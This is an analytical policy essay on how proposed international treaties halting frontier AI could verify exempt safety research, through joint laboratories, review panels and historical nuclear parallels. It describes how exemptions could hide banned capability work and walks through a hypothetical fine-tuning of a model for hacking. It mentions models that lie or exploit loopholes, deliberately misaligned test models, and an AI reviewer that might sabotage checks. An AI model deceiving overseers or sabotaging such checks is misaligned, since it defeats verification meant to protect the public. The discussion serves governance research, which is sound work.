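# Joint staffing, shared laboratories and foreign observers for exempt AI safety research

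## What is a safety research exemption, and how could it hide banned work?

A safety research exemption is a clause in an agreement that limits the development of artificial intelligence (AI). It permits research meant to make AI safer, even where the agreement otherwise bans or limits similar work. No such international agreement is in force, but researchers and campaigners have published several drafts since 2023, mostly because they are concerned that companies will build systems people cannot control. The drafts would halt or slow the making of more capable models. Researchers would still have to find out how dangerous the existing models are and how to build a stronger one safely. That work takes skilled staff, AI chips and powerful models, which a government would also need in order to cheat.

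### What the 2025 draft would restrict

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, published one of the most detailed draft agreements, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It has fifteen articles with commentary and aims to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task, until someone can build it safely. A technical body would run the system under a council that at first consists of the United States and China, each with a veto.

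The main limits apply to training, the process that adjusts a model's weights, which are the billions of numbers that determine what it does. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training. They count arithmetic operations (FLOP) instead:

- Nobody may train a model with more than 10^24 FLOP. This is slightly below the leading edge of 2025: the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24.
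- Nobody may give an existing model more than 10^23 FLOP of further training. The rule covers every model that predates the agreement, including the 50 to 100 that had already passed 10^24 by mid-2025.
- Between 10^22 FLOP and those limits, a developer must first open its code and data to the technical body, use only techniques on an approved list, and obtain written consent from an American and a Chinese inspector at the site.
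- Below 10^22 FLOP, a developer needs no permission.

Any cluster with more computing power than sixteen H100s (a common Nvidia AI chip) would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP, but two years to reach 10^24. An illegally large run on unmonitored hardware would therefore be impractically slow.

Limits on computation alone would not work for long, because algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls to a third each year. Article VIII therefore also restricts research on methods that would make general-purpose models significantly more capable or much cheaper to train, on methods for training outside monitored sites, and on better AI chips or ways of making them. A division of the technical body would classify this research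 as either banned, meaning no state may conduct or allow it, or controlled, meaning it may continue under monitoring.

### What the drafts provide for safety research

Article VIII and its commentary do not mention safety research or alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend) by name. The article restricts only research that would bring superintelligence materially closer or undermine verification, so a safety project that does neither would stay legal without any exemption. But the research that the article expressly encourages is on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis and drug discovery. Alignment research is mostly about how to train general-purpose models, which is the kind of work the first restriction covers.

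The nearest thing to an exemption is in Article IV, on training. The technical body may make exceptions for "safety evaluations", along with self-driving vehicles and medical technology, and these may exceed 10^24 FLOP under its oversight. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes the exceptions more broadly, as specialized runs for "narrow safety or medical purposes". The broader wording matters because a safety purpose could include training a new model, not just evaluating an existing one. The clause does not mention the lower limit of 10^23 FLOP for existing models, the limit most evaluators would run into.

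A companion version of the treaty, on the website of the 2025 superintelligence book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is stricter. Its *Article IV* requires a two-thirds vote of the council for the same exception. Its *Article VIII* restricts any improvement to the methods behind frontier models that would make them more capable or more efficient, again with no exemption for safety. *Article II* defines those methods to include fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on a narrower set of material) but not prompting. A team could therefore try to draw out more of a model's skills by wording requests better, but not by improving its training.

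*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes that states prohibit the development, possession and use of any system above 10^24 FLOP, civilian or military. Article II of the proposed treaty contains no exception for safety research, and a new international agency would take over research on very powerful systems. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews several proposals that similarly exempt research based on where it is done. One would reserve training above 10^23 FLOP for a "Joint AI Safety Laboratory", which would also study alignment, and would prohibit everything above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. The campaign group PauseAI would allow models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 only if their safety can be guaranteed, a condition that a model deliberately made misaligned for research could hardly meet.

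AI Frontiers' August 2026 commentary *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes the most explicit exemption. A laboratory could continue training that improves a specific measure of safety, such as resistance to users who try to trick the model, as long as the training brings no large gain in capability. An inspector could apply this test, but would learn the size of the gain only after the training had happened. The test would also seem to exclude research whose method is to make a model perform as dangerously as it can.

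### The research that states would want to continue

The last kind, dangerous-capability research, tests whether a model can do serious harm. Scholefield and colleagues reproduce a list of the skills that evaluators look for, including cyberattack, deception, weapons acquisition, AI development and the ability to spread copies of itself. The practice is older than any of the drafts. *Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) recounts that OpenAI gave an outside group, ARC Evals, early access to GPT-4 so that it could look for such skills before release, and that Anthropic did the same with two versions of Claude. ARC Evals concluded that the versions it tested were not dangerous in this sense.

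Misalignment research studies models that pursue goals their makers did not intend. Some of these faults arise on their own. Scher and colleagues point to models that lie to users or exploit loopholes in their tasks despite their developers' best efforts. Researchers also produce faults deliberately, because they need a deceptive model to test whether a monitoring tool would catch one, much as a vaccine laboratory needs the virus. Researchers studying how to get useful work out of a model that may be misaligned also need such models to test their methods.

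States that had just agreed to stop AI development would have a strong reason to let safety research continue, because most drafts treat progress in it as grounds for lifting or relaxing the restrictions. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting them once alignment researchers have spent years successfully solving the problems in their field, and they expect the world to direct effort to that research during the halt. Miotti's agency could end the moratorium if it had compelling evidence that it could build such systems safely. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, also lists progress in alignment and interpretability (the study of how models work inside) among the possible grounds for relaxing an agreement, but he considers how to judge that progress an open question.

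Another, more immediate reason is that anyone can download many of the strongest existing models, and no treaty can recall them. Governments would want to know what a criminal could do with those models, and the technical body would need test results to decide whether 10^24 FLOP is still the right limit.

*AI pause will likely backfire*, which opposes a pause, also argues that a halt would lower the quality of alignment research by forcing researchers to try their ideas only on models no stronger than GPT-4. The 2025 draft partly answers this objection by keeping existing models of any size available for study, but the models that most worry the drafters haven't been built yet. Carlsmith, an Anthropic employee, counts this among the difficulties of restraint in the personal essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. The simplest policy is to shut down nearly everything,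 but that would also stop the research that the extra time was meant for.

### The same models, chips, code and people

Exempt research is hard to separate from banned research because both use the same models and software. Tests of dangerous capability are most informative on the strongest model available, which is also the one a developer would choose to improve. The software that trains a model to resist manipulation can also train it to write better programs if someone replaces the data.

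The amount of computing power used does not separate safety research from banned work either. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a study which found that developers produced about half of the algorithmic innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing power than eight H100s. An ordinary-sized safety laboratory could therefore do a good deal of banned research on the side. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a serious program eventually needs a big cluster. Scher expects that a state with a few secret chips would test its ideas on those chips first, then look for a way to run them on large, monitored machines. An exempt project would give the state a respectable reason for the large run.

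Scher and colleagues estimate that thousands or tens of thousands of people could contribute to frontier research. Safety researchers come from this same small pool, and many would be working for the companies that used to build frontier models. Scher classes these companies as high-risk, along with any organization whose legitimate work resembles restricted research. He also expects AI systems to do a large share of AI research by the time any agreement takes effect, and a model that can run safety experiments unaided can probably run banned ones too.

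A state could exploit this overlap by lying about a project. It could also run an honest project and pass the results to a development team elsewhere, and the safety researchers might not know they were part of a violation. The second method seems harder to catch, since the laboratory's records could all be true.

### A worked example: how well can this model hack?

Suppose a government laboratory has a model that predates the agreement, and wants to know how much damage criminals could do to computer networks with it. This case is invented, but the method is ordinary. The team gives the model 100 practice targets, and it breaks into 20 of them.

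That figure may well be too low, because the model may refuse some of the tasks, handle the tools badly, or respond poorly to the wording of the team's instructions. Scholefield and colleagues note that changes of wording alone can shift test results significantly. A criminal with some skill could remove these obstacles, so the team does so first. It fine-tunes the model on worked examples of successful attacks and tests it on the same targets again, and this time the model breaks into 60.

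The team's risk estimate, 60, is the score of an improved model whose weights are now on the laboratory's disks. That model breaks into three times as many targets as the one the team started with. The team could not have made the estimate without producing the improved model, because the evidence for the estimate is that model's performance.

The computation involved can be small. A common rule of thumb puts training at six operations for each parameter (each of the model's weights) and each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. For a model with 100 billion parameters and a billion tokens of examples, this gives

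6 × 10^11 × 10^9 = 6 × 10^20 FLOP,

about a seventeenth of the level at which monitoring begins in the 2025 draft. Eight H100s at their full rated speed would finish in less than a day. The team would need nobody's permission for the run. It might not break Article VIII either, since hacking is arguably a particular application. The more likely violation is a by-product: if the team finds a better way for models to learn from trial and error, the method will probably work on much besides hacking.

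The team also hasn't found the upper limit it was looking for. A score of 60 shows that the model can reach at least 60, but another round of training might bring the score to 75. Scher points out that evaluators currently have no way to establish an upper bound on what a model can do. An honest evaluator has a good reason to keep training the model, because a determined attacker would do the same, so the team has no clear scientific point at which to stop.

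If the team's real purpose were to develop a hacking model, three things would probably look different.

| | Measurement | Development |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | Training stops when the estimate is firm enough for a decision | Training continues for as long as the score rises |
| Repetition | The team starts afresh with each model it has to assess | Each round starts from the best result of the last |
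| Weights | They stay on the test machines, or the team erases them | A military unit, intelligence agency or company receives them |

Exempt safety research and banned work could use the same starting model, chips, practice targets, code and staff, and could produce the same first set of fine-tuned weights and the same rising curve of scores.

Even the three differences are matters of degree. A cautious evaluator trains for longer than a careless one, and has to repeat old tests whenever somebody discovers a new way to draw out a model's skills. The clearest sign of purpose is what the team does with the weights, but that comes after the experiment, and someone can copy the files months later. The researchers can also reuse the recipe from memory. A visitor who spent one afternoon with the team would probably learn little about its intentions.

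### Four arrangements for watching or sharing the work

Scher and colleagues would place American and Chinese auditors inside projects that are "difficult to distinguish from restricted research", and other writers go further. Together, their proposals include four arrangements, which a treaty could combine. In an international facility, several states would own or run the laboratory under a treaty, and the hacking team would work for all of them rather than for the host state. Under joint staffing, researchers from rival states would join the team and share in its decisions. Observers sent by a foreign state or an international body would watch the team's work without directing it. With remote secured access, foreign experts would examine the team's models, code or records from elsewhere, through a system that limits what they can see or copy.

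## Who would decide whether an experiment counts as safety research?

Inspectors usually examine projects that already exist, but under joint staffing, a foreign colleague with a share in the laboratory's decisions could refuse a project before it starts.

The contrast is less sharp in the 2025 draft by Scher and colleagues, because its American and Chinese inspectors can also refuse a training run or demand changes to it. But the hacking experiment in the worked example was too small to need their consent. A joint laboratory's partners could agree to review every project, however small.

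Biology has a working model for such reviews. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), issued in July, covers gain-of-function research, which makes a germ or toxin more dangerous, for instance by making it spread more easily or resist treatment.

### The hacking experiment under joint review

The hacking team would start by writing a plan that states which model it wants to fine-tune, on what examples, with how much computation and for how many rounds, and what will happen to the weights. Scher includes this kind of pre-registration in his catalog of 28 ways to verify research restrictions. He expects it mainly to prevent accidental violations, but it would also make deliberate ones harder to excuse. If a banned experiment came to light later, either the reviewers had misclassified it or somebody had kept it off the register, which would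 itself be a flagrant violation. The weakness, he says, is that the later effects of research are hard to predict. A team that plans to train on a billion tokens, for example, might find a better training method along the way.

The US Government policy handles this uncertainty by counting work as potential gain-of-function research if specialists would see a non-trivial likelihood of a dangerous result, not just a remote possibility. The researcher must attest in writing whether a proposal meets the definition, and the institution must confirm the answer. The policy denies federal money to experiments that do make a biological agent more dangerous, and reviewers may approve a borderline project only after changes that keep it from doing so. A joint laboratory could borrow the test but not these restrictions, because the hacking team makes its model more dangerous on purpose.

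Reviewers from both sides would then read the plan and the code. Scher suggests that an AI system screen the code, experiment logs and research documents, and report only what bears on the agreement, so that human inspectors need not see trade secrets. He notes that outsiders would have to confirm that the right review takes place every time it should, and that the AI system would have to be skilled, hard to trick and not inclined to sabotage the checks. Joint staffing should ease the first problem, since both sides could operate the system together, but it does little to ensure that the system meets those requirements.

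The reviewers could also compare the code with a list of approved methods, but the list in the 2025 draft would not cover a run this small. Scher's catalog has no list of methods. Its closest entries are a review of training code to find new methods and a restriction that lets chips run only approved models. The review covers only code run on monitored chips, so it would miss a method that a state invents and uses in a secret data center. The restriction is difficult because nobody can reliably show that a model is incapable of banned research, and because inspectors would need proof of which model each chip is running. Scher adds that copy protection for films and software, the closest precedent, has a poor record.

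A list of methods would probably allow the hacking experiment, because fine-tuning on worked examples is an ordinary technique and the danger comes from the examples. Scher proposes reviewing training data too, but warns that improvements in data could be hard to detect and even to define.

If the reviewers approve an experiment, somebody has to release the computing time. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, describes proposals under which a training run starts only after all or a majority of the required parties have signed cryptographically. He considers the idea speculative. No prototype exists, and nobody has settled what should happen when a signatory fails to respond. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) warns that states that can grant themselves permissions could undermine international rules.

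A single laboratory could probably manage with something cruder, such as requiring two administrators, one from each side, to log in before the cluster accepts a job. But the experiment needs so few chips that the 2025 draft would not require anyone to monitor them. If the foreign reviewers refused, the host state could legally run the same experiment elsewhere, so a refusal would have little effect unless the treaty also confined this kind of work to jointly staffed laboratories.

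Plans change during a run. Under Article IV of the 2025 draft, the technical body approves a set of small changes in advance, and the developer reports each one when making it. The body may also ask for checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) and order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities. Suppose the hacking model reaches 60 targets out of 100 and the team wants another round to see whether it can reach 75. This is a likely point for measurement to turn into development. The plan should therefore fix the number of rounds, and the team should have to ask the reviewers for more.

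An accidental discovery is harder to handle. Under the US Government policy, a researcher whose work may have become gain-of-function research must stop at once and notify the institution and the funding agency within 24 hours. The 2025 draft would similarly require each state to set up a secure channel for reporting accidental discoveries. But those reports would go to a division where every party has a representative, so reporting a better training method could spread it to all of them.

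The team must also decide who keeps the finished weights. The draft forbids inspectors from taking data out of the building, but it allows the technical body to request the final model of any monitored run. For a model whose only notable skill is breaking into computers, the partners might prefer to encrypt the weights with a key that neither side holds alone, then erase them once the reviewers accept the result.

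The laboratory would record all this. Scher considers record-keeping easier to accept than resident auditors, but weaker as evidence. A cryptographically signed ledger of the code would help a later audit, though it couldn't show that nobody had made an extra copy of the weights. He also suggests that five or more employees from different divisions periodically sign a statement that no banned research is active or planned. This takes little effort, but he expects it to fail against a highly competent adversary. It might work somewhat better in a joint laboratory, where some signatories would answer to another government.

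The last check comes before publication. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) offers a rough guide. It says that some research on assessing dangerous capabilities is in everyone's interest, but that methods for drawing out more of them could be sensitive to share. The team might therefore publish the score of 60 and withhold the examples and the training recipe. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) recommends that every technical paper on alignment include a short assessment of whether its method would help malicious users. Scher sees habit as the obstacle to pre-publication review, because computer scientists often work partly in public, through open code repositories, and would have to stop doing so in high-risk fields.

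This process could take far longer than the experiment. The US biology policy gives its national review body 90 days where practicable, and 30 days for urgent cases, while the hacking run takes less than a day. Scher thinks automation could make pre-registration much faster than existing reviews of medical research.

### Majority, consensus or veto

Suppose a panel of three Americans, three Chinese and one reviewer from a third country has to rule on the plan. Majority rule would require four votes, and consensus would require all seven. If each side had a veto, the plan would go ahead unless the American or the Chinese group formally objected.

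| | Reviewers disagree in good faith | One side blocks work to slow the other | Both sides want the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | If they split by country, the seventh reviewer decides | Fails unless the seventh reviewer joins in | Passes |
| Consensus | The project waits until the team changes or drops it | Succeeds, even by not answering | Passes unless the seventh reviewer refuses |
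| Veto for each side | Either side can stop the project, but has to say so | Succeeds, but in the open | Passes |

The 2025 draft mixes these rules. Both inspectors must consent to an ordinary monitored run, so either can stop it by staying silent. For safety evaluations and other exceptions, the head of the technical body decides, and either power may veto. The exception can include a presumption that the technical body will approve runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. The draft doesn't make clear whether both inspectors would still have to consent. If not, a project labeled as a safety evaluation would be easier to get approved than an ordinary training run, which seems backwards because a state might use the exception as cover.

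Reviewers will probably often disagree in good faith. The Americans might believe that the hacking team needs one more round for a firm estimate, while the Chinese think that 60 is alarming enough. Under majority rule, the seventh reviewer would settle it, and the losing government might have to let its own staff help build a tool that could break into its networks. Neither government seems likely to accept that, and they would probably also disagree over who should appoint the seventh reviewer. Consensus or a veto would push the two groups toward a compromise, perhaps a shorter round with fewer examples.

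The drawback is that either side could block work in bad faith, though its motive for doing so would depend on the project. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) argues that some safety advances give little competitive edge and serve a common interest, and compares them to the safety information that Boeing and Airbus share. A state would gain little by blocking research on such advances, but more by blocking tests that might embarrass its own companies or research that its rival seemed about to finish first.

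Procedural rules can limit the damage from requiring consensus. The laboratory could require written reasons for every refusal and treat silence after a deadline as consent. Consensus would then work almost like a veto, because a side would have to object openly to block an experiment. An appeal panel with power to overrule objections would limit the damage further, but then neither side would really have a veto. Fear of retaliation might also restrain both sides, though retaliation could just as well lead each to block everything the other proposes.

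For two rivals, a veto that must be used by a deadline and explained in writing is probably the least bad choice. It will stop some good research, but under an agreement meant to prevent dangerous models, wrongly delaying an experiment usually does less harm than wrongly approving one.

### When both sides want the result

A veto does not protect against a project that both sides want. The two governments might both want a better hacking model to use against other countries. The researchers might also collude without their governments' knowledge. They would belong to the same profession, work side by side for years and share an interest in a striking result, and some would become friends. If they all want to know whether the model can reach 75, adding more reviewers from the same two groups won't help.

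The US Government policy takes two precautions that a joint laboratory could copy. It bars reviewers who have a conflict of interest with the work under review, which here would exclude anyone on the hacking team or waiting to use its results. It also lets the national review body audit, at random, up to a quarter of the statements in which researchers deny that their work is dangerous. If the body audited the full quarter, a team that filed one false denial a year would have about a 24% chance (0.75^5) of having none of them audited in five years. An audit would catch a false denial only if the auditors recognized the problem. A laboratory with a few dozen projects could audit every statement.

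The other remedy is to give outsiders a say, as the World Health Organization does with the committee that approves research on live smallpox virus. Of the rules in the table, only consensus lets the third-country reviewer stop a project that both powers support. The partners could combine the two ideas by giving that reviewer a veto as well, but this would add another party able to obstruct projects. The 2025 draft limits outsiders' power in its top body, a council that may invite other states to join its debates but gives them no vote unless the United States and China admit them as members.

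### Can reviewers avoid judging intent?

The main objection to these arrangements is that no rule separates safety research from research that makes models more capable. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) defines a project as safety research if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, a simple definition that many researchers would probably accept. But reviewers can't observe a project's aim, and a state that wanted to cheat would claim that its projects met the definition.

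Judging projects by their effects is not much easier. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined whether common safety tests measure anything distinct from general ability. They gave each of 26 chat models a capability score based on twelve standard tests, then calculated how closely the models' safety scores followed it. MT-Bench, which rates how well a chatbot's answers suit people's preferences, correlated 79% with general capability, while the capability tests correlated 68% with one another on average. Many other safety tests also followed capability closely, and the team found it difficult to predict which ones would not. The models are old by now, but the difficulty of prediction is what matters for a review panel.

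*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) accepts that safety and capabilities research cannot be cleanly separated, and proposes funding only projects whose measured correlation with capabilities stays below a threshold. This would replace arguments about motives with a measurement. But Ren and colleagues' method for measuring that correlation compares finished models, while a panel has to rule on an experiment before anyone has run it.

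A better reply is to limit the project's scale, methods and outputs, so that the experiment does little harm even if the team is lying. The panel then need not decide what the project is for. The hacking team, for example, might be allowed to use no more than 10^21 FLOP and only listed techniques, and be required to keep all weights inside the laboratory. Two rival governments would also find such limits easier to apply than a judgment about risk. The US biology policy moved in the opposite direction, from lists to a general assessment of risk, but its reviewers all work under one government.

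The limit on scale is the weakest safeguard. The small-scale innovations that Scher describes took about 10^21 FLOP or less, and the hacking experiment takes 6 × 10^20, so a cap low enough to prevent useful banned research would also prevent ordinary safety tests. A cap would still stop a state from using the exemption to test its ideas at full scale.

Limits on outputs work well for weights, which the partners can lock up or erase, but badly for knowledge, because researchers take it home with them. AI Frontiers suggests that inspectors measure how much a round of training improved a model, then forbid the model's release or any further use of the training environments that produced the improvement. This would come too late to prevent the initial improvement, but it could prevent further gains from the same environments.

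Limits on methods work as long as the research can use existing ones. Most dangerous-capability research can, because the team wants to know what an existing model can do with techniques that an attacker might already have. Caps and lists of approved techniques could govern most of that work without anyone ruling on intent. However, much alignment research involves looking for new ways to train models, which such a list would exclude by design. The panel would have to grant exceptions and, for each one, predict whether the new method would also make models more capable.

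## Should all exempt research be moved to one international facility?

A treaty could ban exempt research everywhere except in one laboratory owned by several states, to stop a host state from bypassing a joint panel. The most complete argument for doing this was made eighty years ago, about the atomic bomb.

### The argument of 1946

In January 1946, a committee under Dean Acheson of the US State Department asked five consultants how the world might control atomic energy. David Lilienthal chaired the group, which included J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had run the laboratory that built the first bombs. They wrote *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report. After seven weeks, the consultants unanimously rejected the plan that most people favored at the time, under which each country would develop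 atomic energy for itself, promise not to make bombs, and admit inspectors.

Peaceful and military programs followed the same steps much of the way, so inspectors at a national plant would have had to judge what its owners intended. The consultants cited an estimate that guarding a single uranium-separation plant would take 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as instruments. They doubted that able scientists would want a job that consisted mostly of looking for bad faith. They also thought that inspectors who did no research themselves would fall behind and be unable to search intelligently for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of.

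The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed an Atomic Development Authority. It would own the world's uranium mines and the plants that produced bomb material, and it alone would study atomic explosives. Countries would keep the work that could not easily lead to a bomb, such as making radioactive tracers for medicine or running small research reactors. Anyone else who mined uranium would violate the treaty, whatever their reason, because "it is not the motive but the operation which is illegal".

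If all exempt research moved to one international facility, finding a project elsewhere would be much stronger evidence of a violation. Suppose a country has 50 honest projects that train models to attack computer networks, and one dishonest project that looks exactly like them. If such work is allowed at any site, an inspector who comes across one of the 51 has about a 2% chance of having found the violation. If the honest projects have all moved to the international facility, an inspector who finds the remaining one knows it is a violation.

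The authority's monopoly on explosives research is the closest historical parallel to exempt AI research. Barnard and colleagues expected little peaceful benefit from it, but they wanted the authority to be the first to learn of any new way to make a bomb, because it would then have to redraw the line between dangerous and safe work. Similarly, the technical body in the 2025 draft by Scher and colleagues could run its own laboratory to get the test results it needs to review its training limits. The laboratory's researchers could also serve as inspectors elsewhere, and this combined job should attract better people than inspection alone.

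### Chips are only partly like uranium

The 1946 argument depended on uranium being physically indispensable to atomic energy. Turning mined uranium into a bomb took so many large and unusual plants that the consultants thought nobody could hide the whole effort. They said control would be vastly more difficult if atomic energy came from clay or iron.

AI chips are comparable to uranium when a project needs thousands of them, but the hacking experiment needed only eight for less than a day. Restricting exempt research to one laboratory would make running that experiment anywhere else a clear violation, but it would not help anyone detect the violation. Nobody builds a uranium-separation plant by mistake, but a student could run the experiment without knowing it was prohibited.

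The ban would also have to name a specific operation, such as fine-tuning a model above a certain size on examples of cyberattacks or deception. An inspector could check for that by reading the training data, but would need a good deal of skill, because a cheat could hide the examples in a large collection of ordinary programming exercises. If the ban instead covered "deliberately misaligned" models, inspectors would again have to judge motives, because ordinary training sometimes produces misaligned models by accident.

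Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, list further differences between AI and early nuclear technology. States owned and paid for early nuclear technology, while companies develop most AI, and knowledge about AI is more public and international. AI development also costs less to enter and is harder to verify. By 2021, AI was already an important part of the economy, unlike atomic energy in 1946.

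### Why the Soviet Union refused

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, who had advised earlier presidents, to present the American proposal. *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946), his speech to the United Nations that June, kept the authority's exclusive powers, including its sole right to study explosives. Baruch added penalties for states that broke the rules and insisted that no country should be able to veto its own punishment. He wanted punishment to be quick because he estimated that a state which seized one of the authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

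The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only after the system of control was working. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, Truman refused to give up American weapons without a guarantee that the Soviet Union could not build its own.

The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied five days later by proposing the opposite order, in which states would ban atomic weapons first (Gromyko, 1946, *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons*). Smith (1946), the American ambassador in Moscow, reported that the proposal also required destroying existing stocks, which only the United States had.

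Gromyko explained his objections the following February, at the UN Security Council's *Hundred and Sixth Meeting* (1947). He said the American plan would preserve a monopoly and put off the ban indefinitely. He also criticized the authority's broad powers, which included owning and managing plants. He refused to give up the veto because, he said, doing so would treat the great powers as likely violators from the start. But he did not oppose punishing violators, provided the Security Council decided on it under its usual rules, and he accepted that an inspection body might make routine decisions by majority vote.

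By then the plan had little chance. When the UN commission voted at the end of 1946, ten members supported it and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet Union could still veto it in the Security Council. Better terms might not have helped. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's papers, notes that he had ordered a crash program to build a bomb in August 1945. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given it up. Zaidi and Dafoe find that by mid-1946 the US administration had also lost whatever hope it had for the plan, and conclude that several causes would each have been enough to defeat it.

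One failure under those conditions is weak evidence that an international laboratory can't work, but it does show which terms rivals are likely to fight over. The leading state will want to see the controls working before it hands anything over, and the other will suspect that the handover will never happen. The 2025 draft avoids the dispute over the veto by giving one to both the United States and China, but either could then presumably block its own punishment.

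### A laboratory that builds advanced AI

The best-known AI version of the 1946 plan has a broader purpose than safety research. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose a single institution with the sole right to develop advanced AI. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do most valuable work at least as well as people.) Member states would prohibit training above a set amount of computation everywhere else. They would enforce the ban through cloud-computing companies at first and later through export controls and a register of chips.

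The consortium would begin with models about as capable as GPT-4 and look for designs that are easier to understand and constrain. It would first try to match existing abilities with a provably safe system. If that worked, it would slowly build more capable systems, and if not, it would stop and wait for a breakthrough. Hausenloy and colleagues do not discuss whether states would agree to this.

Exempting such a laboratory from a halt is a serious problem because the case for the halt is that nobody knows how to build these systems safely, and moving the work to an international site doesn't change that. If the limit on training is so low that going somewhat above it is harmless, every government will want an exception for its own projects. If exceeding the limit is dangerous, the consortium shouldn't do it either. Scher and colleagues prefer a halt to a joint project for much the same reason,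 and say that regulators and international bodies don't know how to align advanced AI any more than companies do.

A joint project could still come at the end of a halt. Finke quotes Scher and colleagues, who list a "globally-monitored AI development project that proceeds with due caution" among the necessary conditions for ending their agreement. Signatories could easily verify that such a project exists, and it would remove the competition that pushes companies to hurry. But Finke points out that the project would reduce the risk only indirectly, since someone would still have to decide when it may go further. It might also become powerful relative to any one member, which gives states a reason never to create it. And if the treaty required a particular state to take part, that state could keep the halt in force by staying out.

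Other recent proposals are for projects that would compete. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes that middle-sized economies pool chips, data and researchers so that they need not depend on the United States or China, which it says hold about 75% and 15% of the world's AI computing power respectively. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) describes a coalition of democracies under American leadership that would ban frontier training outside the project and eventually build superintelligence. The project would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt, in the hope that a big lead would let it slow down at critical moments.

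### A laboratory limited to exempt research

A facility for exempt research could be much smaller because it would work with existing models and have no mandate to build the next generation. The hacking team would need only its eight chips, though research on the largest existing models would take many more.

This narrower mandate avoids most of the problem with the consortium, because the laboratory would not need to exceed the limits on new training. But its alignment research could still produce methods that help developers everywhere build stronger models. Hausenloy and colleagues warn that if their proposed consortium learned to get the same ability out of a smaller opaque model, somebody could apply the technique to the largest models and make them far stronger. For this reason, Hausenloy and colleagues propose vetting research before sharing it, even with scientists from member states.

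The laboratory's mandate might also grow. A laboratory with good researchers, strong models and a legal monopoly could often argue that the next safety question requires a somewhat better model. The treaty should probably set a limit on its training runs that the laboratory's management cannot raise.

### The host country and legal immunity

Hausenloy and colleagues want a politically and geographically neutral site. The 1946 consultants preferred to spread the authority's plants among countries, because a UN guard could offer little more than token resistance to the host country's army. If one country seized the plants on its soil, the others would still have plants on theirs. Forethought similarly proposes distributing data centers among the founding members, with half in the United States, and giving the leaders of every founding state access to switches that shut the centers down.

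This kind of balance worked in theory for nuclear weapons because other states would have had months to respond to a seizure. But a state that seized a readable copy of a model could use it the same day. A neutral country therefore seems a better host for a small safety laboratory than either rival. It would have less use for the weights and fewer chips to run them on, although it might be worse at keeping foreign spies out.

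States normally protect an international organization's premises from search and its staff from prosecution for their official acts. Without that protection, the host's police could get a warrant and seize the laboratory's disks. But immunity can also protect staff who steal secrets. Hausenloy and colleagues propose prison for staff who leak secrets. Since a laboratory has no courts, the treaty would have to name a state to prosecute them and require the director to lift their immunity. Leaving each government to try its own citizens would be simpler, but would fail when the government had ordered the theft. Baruch suggested holding individuals criminally responsible, as at the Nuremberg trials, but this would need a court that both powers accept.

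### Staff, votes and control of the weights

The 1946 consultants wanted nationality to count heavily in recruitment, while Baruch put competence first. Hausenloy and colleagues would also consider conflicts of interest and security checks. They would let many states join the ban but only a few take part in the most sensitive research. A nationality quota for the whole building would do little to detect cheating if Americans and Chinese worked on separate floors, so the quota should apply to each project and to the administrators who control the computers.

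Forethought's plan was written for allies, and its voting rules would be hard to reuse between rivals. The United States would hold 52% of the votes and could decide most matters alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members. China would be welcome to join, but not as a founder. Rivals would each need the power to stop a project, as under the veto described earlier.

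The plan's method of protecting weights applies better to exempt research, since it resembles the shared key suggested for the hacking model. Each founding member would hold part of the encrypted weights, and nobody could read the model unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. Forethought proposes this only if it is technically feasible. Even if it is, the chips must be able to use the weights during an experiment, so a split key protects a stored model better than a running one.

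A joint laboratory would also depend on whoever supplied its chips. Forethought would make the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany founding members partly because the chip industry depends on them, and would leave Taiwan out of the founding group to make Chinese participation more likely. The state that controlled the laboratory's supply could slow research it disliked by delaying replacements, without using its veto. The laboratory could protect itself by buying several years' stock at the start, which is affordable for a small cluster, though the chips would become outdated.

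### If a member withdraws

Most arms treaties allow a member to leave. Finke recommends four months' notice for an agreement to limit AI, so that the remaining members have time to react to a new competitor outside the treaty. Four months is about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data center has taken so far. That notice period is far too long for a shared laboratory, because a departing state's staff could spend it copying whatever they could reach.

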